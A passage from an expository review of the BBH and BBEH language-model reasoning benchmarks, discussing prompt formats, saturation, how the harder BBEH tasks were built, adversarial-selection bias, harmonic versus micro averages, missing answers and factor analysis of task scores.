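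The format of the reasoning has a smaller effect on average. Gunasekara and Ratnayake had two large general-purpose models write a plan for each BBH question and then follow it. Plans in prose led to slightly better answers than plans in JSON, a rigid data format. LLaMA-3.1-405B scored 87.27 per cent with prose and 85.05 with JSON, and Mistral-Large scored 85.57 and 83.14. Adding five sample questions without answers to the planning prompt changed the scores by about a point at most.

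However, averages can hide large changes on single tasks. Cohen and Cohen rewrote BBH's worked examples as records of a Python-like program running step by step. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models averaged 86.4 per cent with this format and 85.5 with the ordinary examples. But the new format raised its score on Multistep Arithmetic from 73.7 to 87.9 and on Hyperbaton from 85.8 to 97.9, and lowered its score on Geometric Shapes from 53.3 to 40.0. Someone comparing two models on a single task could easily mistake an effect of this size for a difference in ability.

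### When the instruction changes the question

If a prompt is vague about what counts as a correct answer, asking the model to reason will not necessarily make up for it. Kazemi and colleagues came across this problem when they ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, on the original BBH tasks without worked examples. It averaged 85.2 per cent overall but only 42.0 per cent on Disambiguation QA, where guessing would score 33 per cent. The older text-davinci-003 had scored 70 per cent on the same task with three examples and no written reasoning.

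Gemini chose "ambiguous" too often. For the sentence "Alex told us that they could not meet", its output listed both Alex and some unmentioned group as possible meanings of "they". The sentence can legitimately be read as ambiguous, but the stored answer is different.

The original instruction asks the model to explain what the pronoun refers to or state that it is ambiguous. Kazemi and colleagues instead told the model to try to work out the meaning from the context and answer "ambiguous" only if it could not. In several cases, this change led Gemini to choose the expected answer. They did not publish a new score for the whole task, so the size of the effect is unknown.

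Worked examples would probably have helped too, since they show how much doubt the question-writer would tolerate. Kazemi and colleagues note that some BBH tasks become slightly ambiguous without examples, because their makers designed them to be used with some. This probably affects reasoning models as well, since they still have to know what the question means, even if they may not need to be told to think. The evidence on reasoning models is thin, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was not one.

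### What a tester should fix and report

A BBH score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the worked examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, scored 56 per cent when asked to think step by step without examples and 73 per cent with three examples. GPT-4 scored 78 and 88 per cent. Testers still use BBH's original examples, as Do and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments, but they should say whether their version corrects the faulty reasoning in those examples.

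The same examples do not work equally well for every model. *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that models with extra training in following instructions did worse with three examples than models without that training. Li and colleagues had to tell the chat models explicitly to follow the pattern of the examples. Any such instruction belongs in the report, along with the exact wording of the question.

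BBH does not set aside any questions for developing prompts. Testers who write their own and adjust them until the score on the full suite improves may just be fitting them to those questions. Cohen and Cohen avoided this by using 60 questions from each task for development and testing on the rest, which left 190 for most tasks.

How much a model may reason before answering is a separate setting. Some models have a switch that turns long reasoning on or off, and others have several levels of effort. A model's name without this setting does not identify what the tester ran. Kazemi and colleagues, for example, include the level when they list one OpenAI model as "o3-mini (high)".

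A tester should also state whether the model could run code. If it could, the fairest comparison is with other models that had the same tools, and a second run without tools shows how much the tools affected the score. In Li and colleagues' tests without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent when it could run Python and 75 per cent when it had to predict the output of its own programs.

Finally, the tester has to limit the length of each reply, usually in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, a model that is reasoning correctly can be cut off before it reaches the answer. On BBEH's version of Tracking Shuffled Objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash updated the full list after every swap and ran out of tokens on 25 per cent of the questions. Kazemi and colleagues point out that it could have saved space by first removing swaps that cancel each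 other out. Its 9 per cent score on that task therefore partly reflects an inefficient method and the token limit.

The same problem may affect the results that He and colleagues report on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Qwen3-4B scored 32.8 per cent with direct prompting but only 18.8 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. He and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the questions, which they say do not depend much on multi-step reasoning. But the chain-of-thought replies averaged 510 tokens, with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that a limit of 512 tokens cut most of them off, perhaps before the model had answered. Publishing the limit and the share of replies that reached it would let readers distinguish poor reasoning from truncated replies.

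## Replacing tasks that models have mastered

By mid-2024, the best language models answered more than 90% of BBH questions correctly. The scores below come from two documents that Anthropic released with new models, the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) and the *Model Card Addendum* (October 2024). The Google and Meta figures originally come from those companies' own reports. All of the models had three worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting.

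| Date | Model | Developer | BBH score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 86.8 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 400B, before instruction training | Meta | 85.3 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 89.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 93.1 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | 93.2 |

For comparison, text-davinci-003 had scored 72 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, and the average human rater 68.

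The last two rows show saturation most clearly. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on its predecessor from 59.4 to 65.0 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 71.1 to 78.3 per cent on competition mathematics problems. On BBH it gained only 0.1 points, or about seven questions out of 6,511. The standard error of a score near 93 per cent on that many questions is about 0.3 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

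Kazemi and colleagues observed that developers had stopped reporting BBH by early 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's later report on that family of models, fits this observation and illustrates the models' progress with programming, science and competition mathematics. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0 per cent and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5. If the weaker of two models already scored 89 per cent on BBH, the gap between them could be at most 11 points.

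### Saturated for whom?

Researchers use different thresholds for saturation. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of published scores, counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80 per cent, and finds that nearly every benchmark released before 2025 meets this definition. Every model in the table above scores over 80 per cent. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, also describes BBH as saturated for most modern models.

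*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), however, applies its own saturation index to 60 benchmarks and names BBH among those that remain unsaturated despite long exposure. It also finds that benchmarks with more questions tend to be less saturated on this index, which may help explain the result. With 6,511 questions, BBH can still detect small differences between strong models. A one-point gap between two models scoring near 93 per cent is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference.

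Those differences may not mean much. A model that scores 93.2 misses about 440 questions, and some of them are badly posed or have debatable answers, as the earlier examples from Object Counting and Disambiguation QA showed. A model that gains a point at this level may have become better at reasoning, or its answers may just match the answer key more often on such questions.

BBH is more useful for small models than for large ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 86.6 per cent on it, up from its predecessor's 73.7. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) still uses BBH to compare training methods on models with three or four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training with these methods, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72.8 per cent on Reasoning about Colored Objects and 31.2 on Logical Deduction with seven objects. Qwen3-4B scored 94.8 on Reasoning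 about Colored Objects. Small models still have plenty of room to improve on at least some of the tasks.

### How Kazemi and colleagues built the replacements

Suzgun and colleagues had picked out tasks on which models were already failing. By 2025 a BIG-bench task that still defeated the leading models and was also easy to score would have been hard to find, so Kazemi and colleagues made their own. They worked through the 23 BBH tasks one at a time:

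1. They took the domain of the old task and the skills it seemed to require.
2. They wrote a harder task in the same area, or adapted one from an existing research dataset.
3. They ran the new task on two reference models, the general-purpose Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini "thinking" model trained to reason at length.
4. If either model scored 70 per cent or more, they made the task harder or swapped it for another, and tested again.
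5. They accepted the task once both models were below 70 per cent.

BBH's selection let in tasks that chain-of-thought prompting soon made much easier. BBEH avoids this by checking tasks against a reasoning model as well as a general-purpose one, so a task that passes has already proved hard for at least one model that writes out long reasoning.

Unlike BBH's criterion, the 70 per cent limit also involves no comparison with people. It guarantees that the reference models have room to improve, but a task can meet the limit even if people score lower on it than the models do.

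Repeated testing and revision make it more likely that a task will pass by chance. Suppose a reference model would score 72 per cent on an unlimited supply of questions, but the builders test it on only 200. It will score below the 70 per cent limit about a quarter of the time. If the builders make three revisions that have no real effect, and test each on fresh questions, the task has a better than even chance of passing at least once. This is a minor worry for BBEH as a whole, because most strong models of early 2025 scored far below the limit on average. It would matter more if a builder stopped revising as soon as scores fell just below the limit.

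### Boolean Expressions: when longer is no harder

Kazemi and colleagues tried to make BBH's Boolean formulas harder by lengthening them, but the model still solved them. The formulas use the same words and brackets as Python code, and the model evaluated them as Python, working inwards to the smallest bracketed part and replacing each part with its value. Lengthening a formula only added repetitions of a procedure that the model could already carry out reliably.

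They then replaced some of the operands, the True and False values that the formula combines, with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". A simplified expression of the new kind might read:

`( The capital of Canada is Ottawa ) and not ( False or False )`

The sentence is true, and so is the part after "and", so the whole expression is true. Someone who thinks the capital is Toronto will answer False even if they apply every rule of logic correctly. A Python interpreter cannot run the line because a sentence about Canada isn't valid code.

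Besides blocking a shortcut, the BBEH revision requires general knowledge and the ability to switch between reading sentences and manipulating symbols. The BBH version tested almost nothing but logic. A model that knows each fact with 98 per cent reliability would get all the facts right in a formula with ten sentences only about 82 per cent of the time, so some errors on the new task may have nothing to do with Boolean logic. A model with access to code could still translate each sentence into True or False and evaluate the resulting formula in Python, much as in Chain of Code.

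### Buggy Tables: repair first, then calculate

Buggy Tables, which replaces Penguins in a Table, uses much larger tables that a faulty program has written incorrectly. The prompt describes the fault and gives the information needed to undo it. The model has to reconstruct the table and then calculate something from it, often using only the rows that meet a condition.

A miniature version shows the difficulty. Suppose a program has recorded how many cups of coffee and tea somebody drank, but dropped an empty cell and moved the next value to the left:

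| Day | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 3 | |
| Wednesday | 1 | 4 |

According to the prompt, the missing cell was Tuesday's coffee, so Tuesday's 3 belongs under tea and the total for tea is eight cups. Adding up the column as printed gives five.

With three rows this is trivial. In a large table the model must apply the correction in the right places, keep the corrected values separate from the printed ones and carry them through the calculation without error. It also has no options to choose from, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong.

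### Temporal Sequences: from one free slot to everyone's calendar

In the BBH version of Temporal Sequences, the model must find the free slot in one person's day. In the BBEH version, it receives several people's calendars for a working week, along with constraints on when they can meet. It must find the longest meeting that everybody could attend and count the possible times for a meeting of that length.

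Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same type. Ana and Ben both work from 9:00 to 17:00. Ana is busy from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 12:00 to 13:00. Ben is busy from 10:00 to 10:30 and from 15:00 to 16:00. They are both free at these times:

- 10:30 to 12:00, which is 90 minutes
- 13:00 to 15:00, which is 120 minutes
- 16:00 to 17:00, which is 60 minutes

Before accounting for lunch, the longest possible meeting seems to be 120 minutes, with one time available. If Ben needs an hour for lunch between 12:30 and 14:00, he is free at 13:30 at the earliest, which cuts the afternoon slot to 90 minutes. The answer becomes 90 minutes, with two times available, so overlooking the lunch constraint makes both numbers wrong.

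A full question has more people, days and conditions, all of which can interact. There is no partial credit, so a model that finds the right length but miscounts the slots gets zero, as does one that cannot interpret the calendars at all.

### Five ways to add difficulty

The same few techniques recur across BBEH, often several in one task:

- **More steps:** the model has to follow a much longer series of swaps in the new version of Tracking Shuffled Objects.
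- **Longer input:** the tables in Buggy Tables are far bigger than the one about penguins.
- **Distractors:** the new Object Counting task mixes the things to be counted with many that don't matter.
- **Joined questions:** the replacement for Snarks, SARC Triples, asks whether each of three online comments is sarcastic and gives credit only if all three answers are right.
- **Rules learned from the prompt:** the language puzzles that replace translation errors require the model to infer an unfamiliar grammar, and other tasks alter a familiar rule, such as the order of the alphabet.

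Some of these techniques lower scores without testing a harder skill. Suppose a model judges sarcasm correctly 80 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will answer every question correctly in 51 per cent of groups of three, although its grasp of sarcasm is the same. Joining questions does make guessing less effective, because someone who guesses gets only one group in eight right, compared with one single question in two.

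Adding steps also makes a task harder without necessarily requiring a different ability. A model that completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time will finish ten steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37 per cent. Reliability over a hundred steps is worth measuring because much useful work requires it. But the low score results from small errors accumulating, and isn't evidence that the model doesn't understand the individual step. Having to learn a new rule from the prompt comes closer to requiring a different ability.

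### What happened to the scores

Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not one of the reference models, was tested on both suites. On Temporal Sequences, it answered 247 of 250 questions correctly (98.8 per cent) in the BBH version and one of 200 (0.5 per cent) in the BBEH version. Its overall score was 85.2 per cent on BBH and 23.9 per cent on BBEH.

Guessing explains only a small part of the overall drop. Random answers would score about 25.7 per cent on BBH, so by the earlier formula a model that scored 85.2 per cent answered roughly 80 per cent of the questions without guessing. On BBEH it answered at most about 24 per cent without guessing. Most of the drop must come from longer problems, unfamiliar rules, stricter answer requirements and the partly different skills the new tasks test.

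BBEH's questions are about six times as long on average as BBH's, and the replies about seven times as long. Reply length is a rough measure of how much reasoning a task demands, since replies may also contain rambling or repetition, but it directly affects the cost of testing. Although BBEH has fewer questions, a complete run involves about four times as much input and five times as much output as a run of BBH. Longer replies are also more likely to hit a token limit.

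BBEH can be too difficult to tell small models apart. *ReSyn* started from a model with about seven billion parameters that scored around 70 per cent on BBH. It reports that on BBEH the model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer to each task, and clearly beat that program on only three of the 23 tasks. Further training raised the model's overall score to 14.29 per cent, a relative gain of about 27 per cent, and the model then clearly beat the program on seven tasks. For a model of this size, BBH still provides more information on most skills.

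### The trouble with tuning a test against two models

Like BBH's selection, revising a task until a particular model fails tends to put that model at a disadvantage. If the Gemini reference models were unusually bad at reading damaged tables, for example, the builders would have accepted Buggy Tables quickly, and might have discarded or kept revising a task that was harder for other models. Both reference models also came from Google, so they may have shared weaknesses.

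The 2021 study *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* used 18 language models in turn to remove easy questions from four existing tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on one of these tests, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45 per cent. Filtering made the tests harder for all the models, but their ranking depended on which model had done the filtering, and models that shared its underlying network did disproportionately badly.

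The filter also kept too many questions on which human labellers disagreed. BBEH's algorithmic tasks largely avoid this problem because a program can calculate the answer. The risk is greater for tasks like the one that replaced Ruin Names, in which the model chooses the funniest caption for a cartoon. Making such a task harder may simply mean choosing captions that people disagree about.

Kazemi and colleagues revised whole tasks for BBEH, whereas the 2021 filter selected individual questions based on one model's answers. A task with new rules is less likely to depend on the quirks of one model than a set of questions that the model happened to miss. Even so, comparing a reference model with any other model on BBEH is unfair to the reference model, so the suite is unsuitable for ranking them.

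Kazemi and colleagues reply that the tasks were also hard for other models. The best general-purpose model they tested scored 23.9 per cent, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini (high), scored 54.2 per cent. OpenAI's model was unrelated to the reference models, but it still missed nearly half the questions.

Other researchers have since reproduced part of this result. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) ran BBEH on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and on a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. Both came within one percentage point of their published overall scores. Llama answered 7.9 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt, and 21.0 per cent correctly at least once in eight attempts. The scoring program found no answer in 42.9 per cent of Llama's replies. Among replies with a recognisable answer, accuracy was still only 14 per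 cent, so the formatting problem accounts for only some of the difficulty.

This evidence shows that BBEH is hard for other models as well as Gemini. It is less useful for judging whether the rankings are biased, because a suite can be hard for every model and still be somewhat harder for one family. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is closely related to the reference models, had the best result among general-purpose models, which hints that the suite is not strongly biased against Google's models. But its lead might have been larger on a suite tuned against another company's models.

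A fairer check would compare model families directly. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful requests that at least two of five model families had refused. To check whether this favoured those families, it compared 15 of their models with three from other families on the same 2,345 questions. For BBEH, one could measure how much the scores of Gemini and other models drop between an independently built reasoning test and BBEH. A larger drop for Gemini would suggest bias, though differences in training could also produce one.

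Builders can also reduce the problem in advance by selecting tasks with models from several companies. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, began with 599 candidate tasks on which leading models scored too well. Its builders kept the simulated workplaces with the lowest average scores from three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Selecting by this average can still favour a fourth company's model, but the result depends less on any one model's weaknesses.

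It also helps to have people review the questions that models fail. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, tested 2,200 candidate questions on four models, each from a different company. No more than two of the models answered 1,013 of the questions correctly, and all four missed 147 of these. Human reviewers checked such questions before they were used, because they could be hard, ambiguous or invalid.

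### How quickly the harder tasks became easier

BBEH is already considerably less difficult for newer models. Google released Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, on 2 April 2026, according to *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), a page by the model-testing company Vals AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model's documentation, lists BBEH scores for the whole family and for an older model, Gemma 3. It does not specify the type of average, which can greatly affect BBEH scores, but the listed scores are presumably comparable with one another.

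| Model | BBEH score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, without long reasoning | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4 |

Size alone cannot explain the improvement. Gemma 4 31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, and even the smallest Gemma 4 model, with about five billion total parameters, beats the older model. The Gemma 4 models can reason at length before answering, while the older model ran without this ability, and this difference probably accounts for much of the gap. Gemma 4's main training text ends in January 2025, a month before BBEH appeared, so the model is less likely to have memorised the new questions. However, later stages of training could have included them, and some of the datasets that BBEH borrowed from are older.

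Published descriptions of BBEH have lagged behind model scores. *SUPERNOVA*, also from April 2026, says that the suite was designed to resist saturation and that strong reasoning models reach 50 per cent on it. Gemma 4 31B had already scored well above that.

Models have also improved quickly on other difficult tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, and that models now saturate in months tests that were supposed to last for years. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, calls the repeated introduction of harder tests "serial replacement" but argues that nobody has yet shown that benchmarks' useful lives are getting shorter. Showing this would require an agreed definition of usefulness, dated scores and estimates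 of their uncertainty.

Repeatedly replacing tasks also has drawbacks that harder questions don't remove. Somebody has to write and check the new tasks, and other researchers have to adopt them and agree on how to run them. Scores from the old suite do not carry over, so a record that began in 2022 with BBH effectively starts again with BBEH. Researchers would also have to choose new reference models. Gemma 4 31B averages 74.4 per cent on BBEH, so if it were a reference model, at least one of the 23 tasks would fail the 70 per cent rule.

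## Combining task scores into one number

A run of BBEH gives 23 accuracies, one for each task, but most announcements report only one combined score. That score depends heavily on the kind of average used. For the same answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gets 34.9 on one average and 6.8 on another.

### The two averages

The micro average is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the macro average is the unweighted mean of the task accuracies. On BBEH the two are almost the same, because every task but one has 200 questions. On BBH they can differ more, because Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects have 750 questions each and together account for 23 per cent of the weight in the micro average, compared with 9 per cent in the macro average.

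Kazemi and colleagues use a different average, the adjusted harmonic mean, as BBEH's main score. For *n* tasks with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in per cent, it is

*H* = *n* / [1/(*a*₁ + 1) + 1/(*a*₂ + 1) + … + 1/(*a*ₙ + 1)]

The combined score is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/(accuracy + 1) over all tasks, with accuracy in percent. Without the added 1, a task with no correct answers would require dividing by zero. The 1 is not subtracted at the end, so a model with no correct answers scores 1 and a perfect model scores 101.

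Two imaginary models take two equally long tasks. The first scores 50 per cent on both, and the second scores 99 per cent on one and 1 per cent on the other. Both have a micro average of 50. The harmonic mean, calculated after adding 1 to each score, is 51 for the first model but only about 3.9 for the second, because 2 / (1/100 + 1/2) ≈ 3.9.

### DeepSeek R1's score, step by step

R1 answered 1,577 of BBEH's 4,520 questions correctly, a micro average of 34.9 per cent. The table shows how much each task adds to the sum of fractions in the harmonic mean.

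| Task | Accuracy (%) | 1/(accuracy + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Object Properties | 0.0 | 1.000 |
| Temporal Sequences | 0.0 | 1.000 |
| Geometric Shapes | 1.5 | 0.400 |
| Buggy Tables | 4.5 | 0.182 |
| Hyperbaton | 6.0 | 0.143 |
| Shuffled Objects | 6.0 | 0.143 |
| Zebra Puzzles | 8.0 | 0.111 |
| The other 16 tasks together | 19.5 to 77.0 | 0.386 |
| Sum | | 3.365 |

R1's harmonic mean is 6.8, which is 23 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, 3.365. The two tasks with no correct answers account for 59 per cent of that sum, while the 16 tasks on which R1 did best account for 11 per cent. The harmonic mean therefore reflects very little of R1's performance on the tasks it can do.

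Changing a few of the accuracies makes this clearer:

| Change to R1's results | Micro average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 6.8 |
| One correct answer on each of the two zero-scoring tasks | 34.9 | 8.5 |
| 10 per cent on each of the two zero-scoring tasks | 35.8 | 14.9 |
| 100 per cent on all eight tasks where R1 already scores above 50 | 47.2 | 6.9 |

R1's harmonic mean would more than double if it answered 40 more questions correctly in two of its lowest-scoring tasks, but would hardly change if it answered 555 more correctly in its eight best tasks.

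### Generality, or one bad task?

Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because people use language models for very varied work, so a general reasoner should be competent at all kinds of tasks. A micro or macro average can look good even when a model excels at some tasks and fails at others. That criticism is fair for R1's average of 34.9, which doesn't show that the model got nothing right on two of the 23 tasks.

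But the harmonic mean can hide just as much. A model with perfect scores on 22 tasks and zero on the last would get 18.9, ranking below a model that scored 18 per cent on every task, which would get 19.0. Probably only users whose work consisted entirely of the task the first model can't do would prefer the second.

In the published results, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, similarly had a higher harmonic mean than R1 (8.0 to 6.8), even though R1 beat it on 16 tasks, tied on one and lost on six. Two more correct answers would have put R1 ahead, as the table above shows.

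Luck matters a good deal when accuracy is near zero. A model with a true accuracy of 1 per cent will get none of 200 questions right about 13 per cent of the time, and four or more right about 14 per cent of the time. The task adds 1 to the sum if the model gets none right, but at most a third if it gets four or more right. For this reason, Kazemi and colleagues went back to the micro average for BBEH Mini, which has only 20 questions per task.

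The size of the added constant is also arbitrary. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads R1 by 9.8 to 6.8 with a constant of 1, but the two would be practically level, at about 18 each, if the constant were 5.

A more basic objection is that the harmonic mean gives the most weight to whichever tasks ended up hardest, although nobody chose those tasks as the most important. BBEH made its tasks hard enough to bring scores below its 70 per cent limit, but it overshot by very different amounts on different tasks. On Temporal Sequences, 11 of the 12 models tested scored below 10 per cent. If the questions had involved fewer calendars, the same models would presumably have answered some correctly and had much higher harmonic means.

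The harmonic mean works better once a model has no scores near zero. The lowest task score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high) was 16.0 per cent, on the cartoon-caption task, and its two averages are fairly close, at 54.2 and 44.8. For weaker models, the harmonic mean is best read as a warning that the model scored near zero on at least one task. The task scores show where that happened, and publishing all 23 lets readers calculate whichever average they want.

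### Two sets of totals for the same experiments

In the abstract of their February 2025 preprint, Kazemi and colleagues report harmonic averages of 9.8 per cent for the best general-purpose model and 44.8 per cent for the best reasoning model. In the abstract of the version published that July by the Association for Computational Linguistics, they give 23.9 and 54.2 per cent and call these figures "accuracy". The models and their answers are the same, but someone who read only the abstracts could easily conclude that the best general-purpose model had more than doubled its score in five months.

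The preprint mixes up the averages at one point. Its text gives the score for random guessing as 8.4 per cent, which is the micro average, but refers to a table that lists the harmonic mean, 2.4.

| Model | Year reported | Micro average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2025 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 18.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2025 | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 22.3 | 6.0 |
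| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 34.9 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 2025 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 74.4 | not given |

The last row is the Gemma 4 score for which Google DeepMind did not specify the type of average in the model's documentation. The same list gives 19.3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, which suggests a micro average because it is close to that model's earlier micro average of 18.8 and far from its harmonic mean of 4.9. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) confirms this by labelling the row "micro avg".

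Gemma 4 31B's 74.4 should therefore be compared with o3-mini's 54.2, a gain of about 20 points. Comparing it with the 44.8 in the preprint's abstract would inflate the gain to about 30. Gemma's harmonic mean can't be calculated from its micro average, because a model with a micro average of 74.4 could have a harmonic mean of about 75 if it did equally well on every task, or about 4 if it got nothing right on six of them.

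The 74.4 is also unlikely to be the best BBEH score that current models can get. On 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which.

On the 460 questions of BBEH Mini, o3-mini scored 56.7 per cent, R1 37.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 27.0, each two or three points above its micro average on the full suite. The model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored lower on Mini, with 15.4 compared with 19.2 on the full suite. Gaps of this size are not surprising, since the standard error with so few questions is about two points, but they mean that a Mini score cannot replace a full one when two models are close.

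The choice of average also affects whether a result counts as reproduced. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* matched the published harmonic means of two models to within one point, but that is a weak test when nearly all the scores lie between 2 and 10. Llama-3.1-8B got a harmonic mean of 3.1, compared with a published 3.6, while its accuracy on a single attempt was 7.9 per cent, about a quarter lower than the published micro average of 10.6. The model trained on R1's outputs got a slightly higher harmonic mean than the published one (5.5 compared with 5.2), although its accuracy was lower (17.2 per cent compared with 19.2).

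### Replies with no answer in them

A marking program must first find the final answer in a reply, a step called answer extraction. If it finds none, BBEH counts the question as wrong, so a model can score lower than random guessing would. In Shuffled Objects, picking one of the seven partners at random is right 14.3 per cent of the time. R1 scored 6.0 per cent, and the model trained on its outputs scored 2.0 per cent.

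Kazemi and colleagues found that most scores below chance came from replies that never reached an answer. The model could not finish within the length it could handle, and its text eventually degenerated. Random guessing can score higher because it always produces an answer.

R1 scored below chance on four tasks: Object Properties, Geometric Shapes, Shuffled Objects and Zebra Puzzles. If it had scored at chance on those four, its harmonic mean would have been 9.7 instead of 6.8, but its micro average would have risen by only one point. Instructing the model to guess before it ran out of space might have achieved this without improving its reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues replaced every score below chance with the chance score to reduce noise in one comparison of two Gemini models, but they didn't do so for the totals.

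Missing answers were even more common when *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* ran BBEH on five openly available models in 2026.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmonic mean | No answer found (%) | Median reply length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.9 | 3.1 | 42.9 | 2,076 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 20.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2,091 |
| R1-trained Qwen 32B | 17.2 | 5.5 | 34.9 | 7,458 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2 | 5.3 | 49.6 | 17,043 |
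| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1 | 4.0 | 58.3 | 19,316 |

GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, gave no recognisable answer to 58.3 per cent of the questions. Its replies were typically nine times as long as Llama-3.3 70B's, and the experiment capped reply length, so many of them probably hit the cap. Length can't fully explain missing answers, though, because Llama-3.1 8B's replies were about as short as Llama-3.3 70B's, and it still failed to give a recognisable answer ten times as often.

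The same GPT-OSS model had no such trouble on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice testing, searched the model's replies with four patterns, trying each one only if the previous ones had failed. The first pattern found an answer in 91.8 per cent of replies, and the other three found answers in the rest. So the model can state an answer in a usable form, at least when the questions are shorter and the search accepts several formats. A strict search can also fail because of formatting alone. For two DeepSeek models, the first pattern worked only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, mainly because the replies left out a space.

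Harder questions tend to produce more missing answers. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) measured this on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. A model with half a billion parameters gave no readable answer in 12.9 per cent of replies at level 1 and 20.2 per cent at level 5. For a model three times that size, the rate stayed between 3.3 and 8.1 per cent up to level 4, then jumped to 18.1 per cent at level 5. Replies to the hardest problems were also the longest, so the models were not stopping early.

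Testers deal with missing answers in at least three ways, and for GPT-OSS 20B the choice matters more than almost anything else about the test:

- **Count them as wrong,** as BBEH does. GPT-OSS scores 19.1 per cent and Llama-3.3 70B scores 20.3.
- **Put in a random answer,** as *ABCD* does. With BBEH's average guessing rate, GPT-OSS would rise to about 24 per cent and Llama to about 21.
- **Leave them out of the score,** as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does. GPT-OSS would rise to about 46 per cent, and Llama would stay at about 21.

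Leaving out replies without an answer did no harm in that last study, which used a second language model to extract answers, with pattern matching as a fallback, and found one in 99.9 per cent of about 102,000 replies. On BBEH it would be misleading. The questions that GPT-OSS finished were probably the easier ones, so 46 per cent overstates how well it would do on the whole suite with unlimited space. Under this rule, a model could score 100 per cent by answering one question correctly and finishing no others.

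Counting a missing answer as wrong is the most defensible of the three, because a user who gets no answer has not been helped. But the score then depends on the length limit and the extraction program, so it should be reported with the share of missing answers.

### Does the total measure one ability?

Even a carefully calculated total could be an average of unrelated things. Kearns used the public leaderboard's results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 BBH tasks to look for the abilities behind the scores. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations ranged from 0.11 between Sports Understanding and Web of Lies to 0.93 between Penguins in a Table and Reasoning about Colored Objects.

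Psychologists use factor analysis on intelligence tests to explain such correlations with a few hidden quantities called factors. Kearns applied the standard form of the method and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks had in common. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size, because larger models do better on nearly everything. The number of parameters alone explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on the factor. This is a reason not to equate the factor with general reasoning ability or to treat the BBH total as a measure of that ability.

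Kearns therefore built a model that included size explicitly. It also assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, starting at the level of guessing and flattening out near 100 per cent. The single factor then gave way to three main ones:

| Share of common variation | Tasks most closely linked to the factor | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | counting, small tables, dates, simple formulas, film recommendations | in fairly small models |
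| 36% | sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes; to a lesser extent, deduction | in larger models |
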